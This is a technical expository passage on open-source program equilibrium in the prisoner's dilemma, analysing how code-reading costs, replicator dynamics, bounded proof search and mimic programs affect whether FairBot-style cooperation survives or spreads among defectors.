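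### How a small cost breaks the FairBot equilibrium

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, posted a model on the forum LessWrong that penalizes this reasoning. Each program receives a penalty of *e* times its depth. The depth is the number of □ symbols nested inside one another in the program's formula, or the depth of any third program it consults, if that is greater. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, FairBot has depth 1 and PrudentBot has depth 2.

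With the payoffs used here, each program earns the following against each opponent:

| Opponent | DefectBot earns | CooperateBot earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 1 | 0 | 2 − *e* | 2 − 2*e* | FairBot |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 − *e* | 2 − 2*e* | CooperateBot |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | 2 − *e* | 3 − 2*e* | DefectBot |
| DefectBot | 1 | 0 | 1 − *e* | 1 − 2*e* | DefectBot |

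The following best replies hold for any *e* between 0 and 1. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which has the lowest reading cost of the programs that PrudentBot cooperates with. Nobody can exploit FairBot, so the best reply to it is CooperateBot, which cooperates with no reading cost. CooperateBot never retaliates, so the best reply to it is DefectBot, which also has no reading cost. The best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot, and this pair is the only equilibrium in which each player picks a single one of these programs.

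The cost also makes the all-DefectBot equilibrium stronger. In a population of DefectBots, FairBot and PrudentBot would earn as much as DefectBot if reading were free, but the cost leaves them with less.

Garrabrant believes that mutual defection remains the only pure equilibrium when players can choose any modal agent, but hasn't proved it. This would follow if every agent that cooperates with another agent of its own depth also cooperated with a shallower one, because a player could then reduce its penalty by switching to the shallower agent.

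### A mixture that cooperates

Mixed populations do much better. Let *d*, *c*, *f* and *p* be the shares of DefectBots, CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. Their average payoffs are:

- DefectBot: 1 + 2*c*
- CooperateBot: 2(*c* + *f*)
- FairBot: 2 − *d* − *e*
- PrudentBot: 2 − *d* + *c* − 2*e*

Suppose there are no DefectBots, so *d* = 0 and *c* + *f* = 1 − *p*. CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same when 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *e*, which gives *p* = *e*/2. FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same when 2 − *e* = 2 + *c* − 2*e*, which gives *c* = *e*. FairBots make up the remaining 1 − 3*e*/2, and everyone earns 2 − *e*.

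If *e* is 0.1, the population is 10 per cent CooperateBots, 5 per cent PrudentBots and 85 per cent FairBots:

- A CooperateBot earns 2 from 95 per cent of its opponents and 0 from the PrudentBots, for an average of 1.9.
- A FairBot earns 2 from everyone and pays 0.1, leaving 1.9.
- A PrudentBot earns 3 from the CooperateBots and 2 from the rest, for an average of 2.1, and pays 0.2, leaving 1.9.
- A DefectBot that entered would earn only 1.2.

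A DefectBot's payoff would be 1 + 2*e*, so the mixture resists DefectBots as long as *e* is below one third. Everyone earns exactly what two FairBots would earn playing each other, even though two FairBots are not an equilibrium.

Garrabrant interprets the mixture as two layers of free-riding. CooperateBots leave the work of punishing defectors to FairBots, and FairBots leave the work of punishing CooperateBots to PrudentBots. The layers end there, with no further punishers needed to police PrudentBots, because what PrudentBots gain by exploiting CooperateBots makes up for their extra reasoning.

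Critch and colleagues suggested a stronger effect, that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots to extinction, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. In Garrabrant's mixture, some CooperateBots have to remain because PrudentBots survive by exploiting them.

### Whether another program can invade the mixture

Garrabrant also proved that no other modal agent earns more than 2 − *e* in this population. The only agents of depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot. Agents of depth 2 or more can't improve on PrudentBot, which already gets the best possible result against all three residents. An agent of depth 1 would have to defect against CooperateBot, since it can't otherwise average more than 2 before its penalty. It would also need to cooperate with FairBot, because it would otherwise lose more against the many FairBots than it gained against the CooperateBots.

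No agent *X* of depth 1 can do both. Suppose that one did:

1. CooperateBot's moves are trivial to prove, so S can work out how *X* treats it, given consistency. S therefore proves that if S is consistent, *X* defects against CooperateBot.
2. If S proved its own inconsistency, it would also prove that FairBot cooperates with everyone, because FairBot's search would always succeed. To an agent of depth 1, FairBot would then look exactly like CooperateBot, so *X* would treat the two alike. *X* provably cooperates with FairBot, so it would cooperate with CooperateBot too.
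3. These statements conflict if S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. S therefore proves □□⊥ → □⊥, which says that if S proves itself inconsistent, then it is.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves □⊥, its own inconsistency. A system that proves only truths can't do this.

PrudentBot escapes the argument because it can use the consistency of S inside its search, which takes a second level of depth.

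The proof doesn't cover programs that read their opponent's text, such as the altered FairBot that defects against CooperateBot's exact code. If comparing text costs *s*, this program earns 2 + *e* from the game and has costs of *e* + *s*, for a net payoff of 2 − *s*. It can therefore invade if comparing text costs less than PrudentBot's second level of reasoning, as seems likely. It takes over PrudentBot's role until CooperateBots with slightly different code appear.

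### The other equilibria

When *e* is below one quarter, the four-program game has three equilibria. The reasoning for a single population is short:

- Without CooperateBots, PrudentBot's extra reasoning gains it nothing, so only DefectBots and FairBots can remain. They are in equilibrium if everyone is a DefectBot, or if FairBots have a share of exactly *e*. Everyone earns 1 in both cases.
- If both CooperateBots and DefectBots are present, they earn the same only when FairBots make up half of the population. PrudentBot then earns *p* + ½ − 2*e* more than either, so the population isn't in equilibrium.
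- If CooperateBots are present without DefectBots, there must also be FairBots, or DefectBot would do better than CooperateBot. There must be PrudentBots too, or CooperateBot would do better than FairBot. This leaves only the cooperative mixture.

Garrabrant's proof also covers two players who choose different mixtures, and finds no further equilibria.

A commenter on the post noticed that the second case changes when *e* is between one quarter and one third, because PrudentBot's advantage can then disappear. All four programs can coexist with shares *d* = 1 − 3*e*, *c* = *e*, *f* = ½ and *p* = 2*e* − ½. If *e* is 0.3, the population is 10 per cent DefectBots, 30 per cent CooperateBots, 50 per cent FairBots and 10 per cent PrudentBots. Each program earns 1.6, compared with 1.7 in the cooperative mixture.

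The commenter hadn't checked whether some other modal agent could do better. Garrabrant's argument about depth rules out such an agent here too, because an invader would lose more without the cooperation of half the population than it could gain from the CooperateBots.

### Cycles around the mixture

Garrabrant simulated the four programs under replicator dynamics and found that the cooperative mixture is an unstable equilibrium. After a small disturbance, the programs' shares of the population spiral slowly away from it.

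Garrabrant didn't prove this, but a linear approximation to the replicator equation confirms it. Near the mixture, disturbances grow at a rate of *e*²/4 while the shares circle at a rate close to *e*. Each loop is about 19 per cent wider than the last when *e* is 0.1, and less than 2 per cent wider when *e* is 0.01.

In the simulations with small *e*, nearly all starting mixtures of the four programs ended in a large cycle. FairBots make up almost the whole population most of the time. CooperateBots gradually become common because they avoid the penalty. PrudentBots then multiply by exploiting them, and once the CooperateBots are scarce again, FairBots, which have a smaller penalty, replace the PrudentBots. DefectBots remain very rare throughout.

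The payoffs help explain why. Subtracting PrudentBot's average from DefectBot's gives

2*e* − (*f* + *p*).

DefectBot therefore does better than PrudentBot only when FairBots and PrudentBots together make up less than 2*e* of the population, which is 20 per cent when *e* is 0.1 and 2 per cent when *e* is 0.01. In Garrabrant's simulations, the set of starting mixtures that end in defection also seemed to shrink as *e* did. While FairBots dominate, DefectBots decline at a rate of about 1 − *e* and PrudentBots at only about *e*, so far more PrudentBots than DefectBots remain to exploit CooperateBots when they start to spread.

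In a second simulation, new agents joined one at a time and permanently became whichever of the four types would earn the most against the existing population. No newcomer became a DefectBot unless FairBots and PrudentBots were very rare at the start. For *e* below one quarter, this follows from the payoffs. DefectBot isn't the best choice while FairBots and PrudentBots together make up more than 2*e* of the population. Newcomers become CooperateBots only when FairBots make up at least half of the population, so the combined share can't fall to 2*e* except in tiny populations.

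Garrabrant expects most other models of this kind to produce little defection as well, but this is a guess. He describes his post as a first draft that someone should check carefully.

The replicator equation overstates how well PrudentBots persist, because no type ever dies out completely and PrudentBots can always recover from a tiny share. As the loops widen, PrudentBots become rarer and rarer during the long periods when FairBots dominate, and in a finite population they could easily disappear.

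### What happens without PrudentBots

When reading code carries no penalty, FairBots gain on CooperateBots whenever any DefectBots are present, and outbreaks of defection die down. With a penalty of *e*, FairBots gain on CooperateBots only when the DefectBot share of the population exceeds *e*, and CooperateBots keep spreading below that level.

If *e* is below one half, the three remaining programs can all coexist at only one equilibrium, where *d* = *e*, *c* = ½ − *e* and *f* = ½. Each program then earns 2 − 2*e*. For *e* = 0.1, the population is 10 per cent DefectBots, 40 per cent CooperateBots and 50 per cent FairBots, all earning 1.8.

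This mixture is much less stable than the one with PrudentBots. Disturbances grow at a rate of *e*/4 instead of *e*²/4, and at *e* = 0.1 each loop is more than twice as wide as the last. Under a replicator equation with only three types, the population can't settle into a lasting cycle around this mixture. Nearly every starting mixture therefore ends with DefectBots alone, however small the penalty. A smaller penalty does delay the collapse.

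So when reading has a cost, FairBots can't sustain cooperation in this model without some program that exploits CooperateBots.

### Whether depth is the right measure of cost

PrudentBot's cost need not be exactly twice FairBot's. If FairBot's cost is *a* and PrudentBot's is *b*, the same calculation gives *p* = *a*/2, *c* = *b* − *a* and *f* = 1 − *b* + *a*/2, and everyone earns 2 − *a*. PrudentBot's cost doesn't affect this payoff, only how many CooperateBots are needed to support the PrudentBots.

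If reading others lowers FairBot's payoff by *a* = 0.05 and PrudentBot's by *b* = 0.5, the population is 45 per cent CooperateBots, 52.5 per cent FairBots and 2.5 per cent PrudentBots, and everyone earns 1.95. A DefectBot would earn almost as much, 1.9. The mixture is an equilibrium only if *b* is at most (1 + *a*)/2, or just over half a unit when *a* is small, because above that a DefectBot would earn more than the others.

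One commenter on Garrabrant's post argued that the penalty should depend on the opponent. It should be easier to prove that CooperateBot cooperates than that FairBot does, so a penalty based on the length of the proof, or the time taken to find it, would be more realistic. This would change the shares in the mixture but wouldn't restore the FairBot equilibrium, because FairBots would still be penalized for reading each other while CooperateBot would avoid the penalty entirely.

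A penalty based on time would be highest against defectors. FairBot can stop as soon as it finds a proof of cooperation, but no such proof exists against DefectBot, so it has to check every string up to its length limit, and the number of strings grows exponentially with that limit. The penalty would therefore matter most when FairBots are establishing themselves among defectors.

The search could take far less computation. Critch and colleagues assume that programs check strings in alphabetical order, but only to simplify the analysis, since the theorem on mutual cooperation doesn't depend on the order. If both FairBots checked the known proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They would be less flexible, however, because a proof prepared for one implementation may not fit another. Critch and colleagues leave building a FairBot with a practical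 search as an open problem, and they expect that two such FairBots can reach cooperation on an ordinary computer. Programs could also store proofs about opponents they had met before, which would spread the computation over many games.

Searches that take less compute make *e* smaller, which reduces the share of CooperateBots in the mixture and slows the spiral. But CooperateBot remains the best reply to FairBot as long as *e* is above zero.

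### Whether a bounded PrudentBot exists

Garrabrant's programs can search through proofs of any length, which real programs can't do. Critch and colleagues were unsure whether all modal agents have versions that work with limited proof length, and they pose this question about PrudentBot as Open Problem 9.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote a bounded PrudentBot, which cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most *k* symbols each: one that its opponent cooperates with it, and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The program always finishes and cannot be exploited, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with itself.

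The difficulty in bounding PrudentBot is that the original can assume S is consistent when it checks that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The bounded version has to prove, within its own limit, that FairBot's search of the same size fails. That requires a proof, about *k* symbols long, that S has no proof of a contradiction that is about *k* symbols long. Whether such short proofs exist is the bounded consistency problem, which also leaves FairBot's match with CupodTrollBot unsettled.

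For any length *n*, S can check every proof of up to *n* symbols and so prove that none ends in a contradiction, but this takes exponentially many steps. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that even the shortest proof of this fact has length at least *n* raised to some fixed positive power.

The two possible answers lead to very different programs:

| Opponent | If the short proofs exist | If they don't |
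|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot exploits it | PrudentBot exploits it |
| DefectBot | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |

If the proofs don't exist, the bounded PrudentBot makes the same moves as DefectBot against all four programs in Garrabrant's model, but has more deducted from its payoff. It would disappear, leaving the other three programs, and a population of those three nearly always ends in defection. If all programs share one limit on proof length, the cooperative mixture therefore depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

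A larger limit for the second search might avoid the problem. If PrudentBot could check every string that FairBot might consider, it could establish that FairBot's search fails. But the check would be exponentially longer than FairBot's limit. If the penalty reflected that length, it would probably be far more than the half unit that the mixture can support.

### Complexity costs in repeated games

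Economists found a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when players choose simple machines whose complexity is measured by their number of internal states. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An unconditional cooperator needs only one and does equally well against tit-for-tat. Any preference for simplicity therefore undermines tit-for-tat, just as a modelling cost undermines FairBot.

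In 1992 Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied evolution among such machines with the smallest possible penalty for complexity, one that matters only when two machines otherwise do equally well. They concluded, optimistically, that in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma a machine can be evolutionarily stable by their definition only if it ends up cooperating with its own copies.

Cooperation can survive the preference for simplicity, as a two-state machine called tat-for-tit shows. It starts by defecting and changes its move whenever its opponent has just defected. Two copies both defect in the first round, then switch and cooperate forever. An unconditional cooperator never triggers the switch, so tat-for-tit exploits it in every round. The opening defection has almost no effect on the average payoff in a long game. Removing the second state would make the machine simpler, but would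 reduce its payoff by far more than the added simplicity is worth.

Tat-for-tit's stability also depends on the payoffs. Against a constant defector, it alternates between defecting and cooperating. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used here for programs, the defector averages 2, the same as tat-for-tit gets against itself. The defector can then invade because it does better against its own copies than tat-for-tit does against it.

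Tat-for-tit succeeds and FairBot fails because FairBot cooperates with the simpler program that lacks its safeguards. PrudentBot has the same weakness, since it cooperates with the simpler FairBot. CliqueBot avoids this weakness because any program with different code earns at most 1 against it. A population of CliqueBots therefore remains in equilibrium at any reading cost below 1. Garrabrant's model leaves out CliqueBot because it isn't a modal agent, since it compares text instead of proving how its opponent behaves.

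## Whether fair agents can spread among defectors

The stability results assume a population in which fair agents are already common. If DefectBots were there first, FairBots have to grow from a small minority, and until they become common, nearly every agent they meet will defect.

### FairBots and DefectBots alone

Suppose FairBots have share *f*, DefectBots make up the rest, and reading code costs nothing. A FairBot earns 2 from other FairBots and 1 from DefectBots, for an average of 2*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + *f*. A DefectBot earns 1 from everyone. FairBots do better at any share above zero, and the replicator equation becomes

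d*f*/d*t* = *f*²(1 − *f*).

The square makes the start very slow. A rare type with a fixed advantage grows exponentially, but a FairBot's advantage is *f* itself, because it gains only when it meets another FairBot. The time needed to get from a starting share *f*₀ to half of the population is

1/*f*₀ − 2 + ln((1 − *f*₀)/*f*₀).

One unit of time here is how long a rare type with a payoff advantage of 1 takes to multiply by about 2.7.

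| FairBots' starting share | Time to reach half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 103 |
| 0.1% | 1,005 |

DefectBots that start at 1 per cent among CooperateBots reach half the population in less than 5 units of time. Once FairBots make up half the population, they spread about as quickly, reaching 99 per cent in less than 6 units.

### The barrier that a modelling cost creates

If a FairBot pays a modelling cost *e* in every game, it earns 1 + *f* − *e* while a DefectBot still earns 1. Growth now depends on the sign of *f* − *e*:

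d*f*/d*t* = *f*(1 − *f*)(*f* − *e*).

The FairBots' share of the population shrinks if it is below *e* and grows if it is above. When *e* is 0.05, a group that starts at 4 per cent dies out, while one that starts at 10 per cent reaches half the population in about 15 units of time, compared with 10 when *e* is zero. In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player *R* and mutual defection gives each player *P*, the threshold is *e*/(*R* − *P*), so a larger gain from cooperation lowers it.

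A proof search that fails takes longer than one that succeeds, so the cost may be higher against defectors. If it is *e*_D against a DefectBot and *e*_F against a FairBot, the barrier becomes

*e*_D/(1 + *e*_D − *e*_F).

FairBots that have 0.5 deducted from their payoff against defectors, and almost nothing deducted against each other, must make up one third of the population to spread. If 0.5 were deducted against every opponent, they would have to make up half.

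CliqueBots face the same kind of barrier, set by the cost of comparing text, and that cost is probably much smaller. But each version of CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself, so it has to cross the barrier alone. Suppose the cost is 0.05 for every program, and five versions of CliqueBot each make up 2 per cent of the population. All five would decline. Five different fair programs with the same shares would spread if they cooperated with one another, because together they would make up 10 per cent.

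### Tit-for-tat and the value of clustering

Tit-for-tat meets a similar barrier in the repeated game, because it cooperates in the first round and loses 1 to every defector it meets. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give the general formula. Let *a* be what strategy A earns against itself and *b* what it earns against B, and let *c* be what B earns against A and *d* what it earns against itself. If each strategy is the best reply to itself, A grows only when its share exceeds

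*x*\* = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a match of *n* rounds, tit-for-tat can spread among defectors once its share of the population exceeds 1/(*n* − 1), which is about 11 per cent when *n* is ten and falls as matches get longer. FairBot's threshold is *e*, the payoff it loses by searching, so the threshold falls when searches take less computation.

In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton proposed two ways for tit-for-tat to get started among defectors: its first users might be relatives, or they might live in clusters and so meet each other more often than chance would predict. The same reasoning works for FairBots. Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability *r* whatever the shares are, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A FairBot's advantage over a DefectBot is then

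*r* + (1 − *r*)*f* − *e*.

If *r* is greater than *e*, the barrier disappears. A modelling cost of 0.05 therefore no longer stops fair agents from spreading once slightly more than one in twenty of their meetings is arranged to be with their own type. Tit-for-tat in a ten-round match needs one meeting in eleven to be arranged this way. Clustering also shortens the slow start. Without a modelling cost, fair agents take 103 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, and an *r* of 0.05 cuts this to about 38.

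Clustering has a stronger effect when agents meet only their neighbours. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* simulates players on a lattice who play several games against each neighbour and then copy whichever strategy scored highest nearby. The error-free runs began with a random mixture that included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players. Defectors spread briefly, and then tit-for-tat predominated. Most of these runs stopped changing after a few tens of rounds.

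FairBots do even better under this rule. On a square grid of DefectBots, where everyone has four neighbours, two adjacent FairBots each earn 2 from the other and 1 from each of three DefectBots, or 5 − 4*e* in total. Every DefectBot earns 4, so if *e* is below one quarter, the surrounding DefectBots all switch to FairBot. Each new FairBot has at least one FairBot beside it, so the growth never reverses. On a grid of 10,000 sites whose opposite edges join up, two FairBots take over within 100 rounds. In a well-mixed population of the same size, about 500 FairBots would be needed at *e* = 0.05. Two adjacent tit-for-tat players would also spread on the grid, but only if they played at least six games with each neighbour.

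### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, where a type below its barrier always declines. In a finite population, a few FairBots may leave enough copies by luck to cross the barrier. Nowak and colleagues modeled this process in a population of fixed size *N*. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual. A parameter *w* between 0 and 1 sets how much of an individual's fitness comes from the game.

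Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours a replacement when a single mutant's chance of taking over is higher than the neutral 1/*N*. They proved that when selection is weak and the population is large, this happens if the mutant's barrier is below one third. FairBot passes the test if *e* is less than one third. Their formula for smaller populations gives a limit of

*e* < (*N* − 2)/(3(*N* − 1)),

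which is one sixth in a population of three and about 0.30 in a population of ten.

Tit-for-tat also needs enough rounds per game to take over more often than a neutral mutant would. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it needs an average of more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, and more than 3 in a large one. Its advantage can be small. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that one tit-for-tat player among 99 unconditional defectors takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant.

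These results led Nowak and colleagues to define evolutionary stability more strictly for finite populations. Selection must oppose both the initial spread of a single mutant and its replacement of the whole population. When reading has a cost, DefectBot is an ESS against FairBot in the traditional sense. But if that cost is within the limit above, DefectBot meets only the first condition of the new definition, because a lone FairBot earns less than the residents but is more likely than a neutral mutant to replace them all under weak selection.

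Selection need not be weak. If fitness is simply the payoff from the game (*w* = 1), the exact formula in their paper gives these chances for a single FairBot among DefectBots:

| Population | Neutral mutant | FairBot, no cost | FairBot, cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 21 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 275 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 127 | About 1 in 85 million |

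With a cost of 0.05, FairBots in a population of 100 out-earn DefectBots once there are six of them, a number they can easily reach by luck. In a population of 10,000 they need about 500, which they almost never reach by luck against steady selection. Under weaker selection, with *w* at 0.1, the chance that a single FairBot takes over a population of 10,000 rises to about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times the neutral chance. Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern for tit-for-tat, which does best in populations of intermediate size.

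### Adding CooperateBots

Real populations are unlikely to contain only defectors and fair agents. Let FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots have shares *x*, *y* and *z*, and suppose reading source code is free. FairBots earn *xz* more than the population average, so their share grows at the rate *x*²*z*. This growth is again slow when *x* is small, so CooperateBots don't help FairBots get established.

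CooperateBots lose ground to FairBots at a rate of *z*. Combining this with the growth of *x* shows that the quantity

ln(*y*/*x*) − 1/*x*

never changes, and this is enough to find where the population ends up. From equal thirds, it ends with 86 per cent FairBots and 14 per cent CooperateBots. From 10 per cent FairBots, 10 per cent CooperateBots and 80 per cent DefectBots, it ends with only about 0.01 per cent CooperateBots, because DefectBots exploit them throughout the long wait for FairBots to become common. Every starting mixture that contains any FairBots ends in full cooperation, with FairBots making up at least half.

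This result reverses if modelling an opponent lowers an agent's payoff. Nearly every mixture of the three types then ends with only DefectBots, but adding PrudentBots instead produces the cycles that Garrabrant found.

A finite population with continuing mutation never settles permanently on one strategy. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models a population of unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. The population kept cycling from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors, even though unconditional defection was the only strict Nash equilibrium. In such a cycle, fair agents have to invade again after every collapse, so their chance of invading affects how much of the time the population cooperates.

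The same kind of calculation is possible for programs. Suppose that mutations are so rare that each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutant appears. Suppose also that a mutant is equally likely to be either of the two absent types, and that fitness equals payoff. The takeover chances then give the share of time that the population spends as each type:

| Population | Modelling cost | FairBots | DefectBots | CooperateBots |
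|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 96% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 13% | 86% | 1% |

Without selection, each type would hold the population for a third of the time. When reading doesn't lower the reader's payoff, a larger population favours FairBots, because CooperateBots rarely replace them by chance. When it does, a larger population favours DefectBots. The lower payoff gives each CooperateBot mutant about a 1 in 40 chance of replacing FairBots even in a large population, and the barrier makes it hard for FairBots to return.

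These percentages depend on the choice of three types. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, warn about this problem in the repeated game. They simulated populations with the same three strategies as Imhof and colleagues, and then with every strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. The three-strategy version modestly but noticeably overstated cooperation, partly because two of its three strategies are cooperative, which biases the result toward cooperation when selection is weak. The set of FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot has the same imbalance.

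### Simulations with a library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of this question for programs that read each other. They applied the replicator equation to the eight-program library whose equilibria they had enumerated, with the same payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1). Because mutual defection gives 0 instead of 1, a rare FairBot's advantage over DefectBots is 2*f* instead of *f*, so it spreads twice as fast.

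The simulations started from 1,000 random populations, with every possible mixture of the eight programs equally likely. Each simulation ran until time 100,000, and continued to 10 million and then to a billion if the programs' shares of the population hadn't settled. A population counted as settled only if no program earned noticeably more than the average and the shares had stopped changing.

All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this library. This implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 99.6 per cent of starting mixtures lead to full cooperation. FairBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent.

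| Programs in the final population | Runs |
|---|---|
| FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot only | 8 |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | 7 |

Any two of these three programs cooperate, so once the other programs have died out, all three earn 2 and selection stops. Their final shares depend on the starting mixture.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with three other libraries. Removing CUPOD did not change the outcome. Adding the two TrollBots lowered the share of fully cooperative populations to 97.5 per cent. CIMCIC restored full cooperation in the largest library, where it survived alongside FairBot in every run.

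The main results assume that FairBot exploits DBot and EBot, the two programs against which its move depends on proof lengths. If FairBot cooperates with both instead, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation, and there is more defection overall than in the main results. A likely reason is that DBot then earns 2 from FairBot instead of −1 and so lasts longer, and DefectBot exploits DBot, which cooperates with it.

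The failed runs show how slowly FairBots can start to spread. Under the second assumption, 41 populations were still at full defection at time one billion, as were 23 in the library with the TrollBots. FairBots hadn't disappeared, because the replicator equation never reduces a share to exactly zero, but they had become so rare that they almost never met. An advantage of 2*f* takes about 1/(2*f*) units of time to bring FairBots back, so a population still defecting after a billion units must have had fewer than one FairBot in every two billion programs. In any real population they would have been extinct. The equation also prevents extinction in the other runs, so FairBots could have recovered in some of them from shares that a finite population could not sustain.

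### What the starting populations and the library contribute

FairBot has an advantage in these simulations from the beginning. If all eight programs have equal shares, the published outcomes imply these average payoffs:

| Program | Average payoff at equal shares |
|---|---|
| FairBot | 1.88 |
| TitForTatBot | 1.63 |
| OBot | 1.38 |
| CooperateBot, EBot and CUPOD | 0.88 each |
| DefectBot | 0.75 |
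| DBot | 0.00 |

FairBot earns the most and DefectBot the second least. More than half of FairBot's total comes from DBot, EBot and CUPOD, which cooperate with it while it defects. Much of its early growth in a typical run therefore comes from programs it can exploit, and these are gone by the end.

Few of the runs resemble a small group of FairBots entering a population of defectors. When every starting mixture is equally likely, DefectBots start with more than half of the population about once in 128 draws, or in about eight of the 1,000 runs. They start with more than 90 per cent about once in ten million draws. FairBots start below 1 per cent in about 7 per cent of draws, so the simulations provide evidence that FairBots can grow from small numbers in a varied population. The two-type calculation is better evidence than the simulations on whether small numbers of FairBots can spread among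 defectors.

Whether fair agents spread may also depend on which programs are in the library. García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of the same complexity and letting evolution determine which ones matter, instead of choosing a few by hand. By that standard, the library is missing counterparts to two of its programs. TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, but no program does the opposite of what its opponent does there. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot, and the library has no program that copies that move. All four libraries also lack CliqueBot and PrudentBot.

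CliqueBot would be a serious rival to FairBot. In a population of FairBots, CliqueBots with identical code and DefectBots, each FairBot earns 1 plus the FairBots' share of the population, and each CliqueBot earns 1 plus the CliqueBots' share (using the earlier payoffs). Whichever cooperative group is larger at the start grows faster and takes over. Selection among defectors therefore favours programs that cooperate with their own kind, largely regardless of whether they are fair to anyone else.

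Duclaux and colleagues' equation omits mutation and any payoff penalty for modelling an opponent. Even a slight penalty would favour CooperateBot in the final populations, and continuing mutation could shift the shares of the programs that tie there.

### How far this answers Open Problem 2

Critch and colleagues asked for conditions under which a population containing FairBots will evolve into one where every agent is G-fair, meaning that it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues report results on four of the ten open problems, but not on this one.

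Under the replicator equation, any positive starting share of FairBots is enough to eliminate DefectBots if the population is infinite and contains only FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots, and if reading code doesn't reduce payoffs. Both remaining programs are G-fair, CooperateBot trivially so. If the population contains only FairBots and DefectBots and reading code does reduce payoffs, FairBots spread only if they start above the barrier or meet each other often enough.

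The eight-program simulations reached full cooperation but mostly failed the stated test, because TitForTatBot survived in 985 of the 1,000 runs and isn't G-fair. It defects against DBot because DBot defects against CooperateBot, even though a short simulation is enough to prove that DBot cooperates with TitForTatBot. Only the other 15 runs ended with every agent G-fair.

More simulations of this kind are unlikely to close the gap, because G-fairness depends on how an agent would treat every possible opponent, while selection acts only on how it treats the opponents it meets. Once only FairBots, CooperateBots and TitForTatBots are left, a TitForTatBot does exactly as well as a FairBot. To become entirely G-fair, a population would need a steady supply of opponents against which agents that aren't G-fair score worse. A more realistic goal would be a population whose members all cooperate with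 each other, which is the outcome in nearly every run of the simulations.

The mixture that Critch and colleagues proposed studying includes PrudentBot, which isn't G-fair either, since it defects against CooperateBot despite an easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates. If reading an opponent's code doesn't lower an agent's payoff, PrudentBots tie with FairBots once the CooperateBots are gone, so selection never removes them. If it does, FairBots need PrudentBots to limit the spread of CooperateBots, so removing PrudentBots to make every agent G-fair would leave cooperation unprotected.

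## How much agents must see of each other

A population of FairBots keeps defectors out only because each FairBot reads the code its opponent is about to run. People, companies and animals rarely have that much access to one another, and a program could show one piece of code while running another. Fair agents can keep defectors out with less information, but how much less depends mainly on how often they mistake a defector for a cooperator.

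### A defector that looks fair

If a mimic displays FairBot's code but always defects, FairBot still cooperates, because it proves that the displayed code would cooperate. If FairBots have share *x* and mimics make up the rest, a FairBot earns 2*x* and a mimic earns 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*. CooperateBots and DefectBots would earn the same amounts at these shares, so FairBot's proof search gives it no protection against a perfect mimic.

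Now suppose that FairBot uncovers a mimic's real code with probability *q*, and then defects. On average the mimic earns 3 − 2*q* from each FairBot, and a FairBot earns *q* from each mimic. FairBots out-earn mimics only when

*x* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If FairBots uncover 90 per cent of mimics, they must make up more than 11 per cent of the population. If they uncover 60 per cent, they must make up more than two thirds, and if they uncover half or fewer, no share is enough.

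Tit-for-tat faces the same barrier in a repeated game that continues after each round with probability *q*. A defector exploits tit-for-tat in the first round, and a mimic exploits FairBot in a fraction 1 − *q* of their matches. When reading is unreliable, FairBots therefore lose their main advantage over tit-for-tat, the ability to grow among defectors from any share above zero.

### Secret handshakes and green beards

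Agents that can't read each other's code might still recognise a signal. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) studied games with several evolutionarily stable strategies that have different payoffs. A population can get stuck at a low-payoff strategy, and Robson showed how a mutant with a "secret handshake" can displace that strategy. The mutant gives a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff, plays the better strategy with others that give the signal, and plays the residents' strategy with everyone else.

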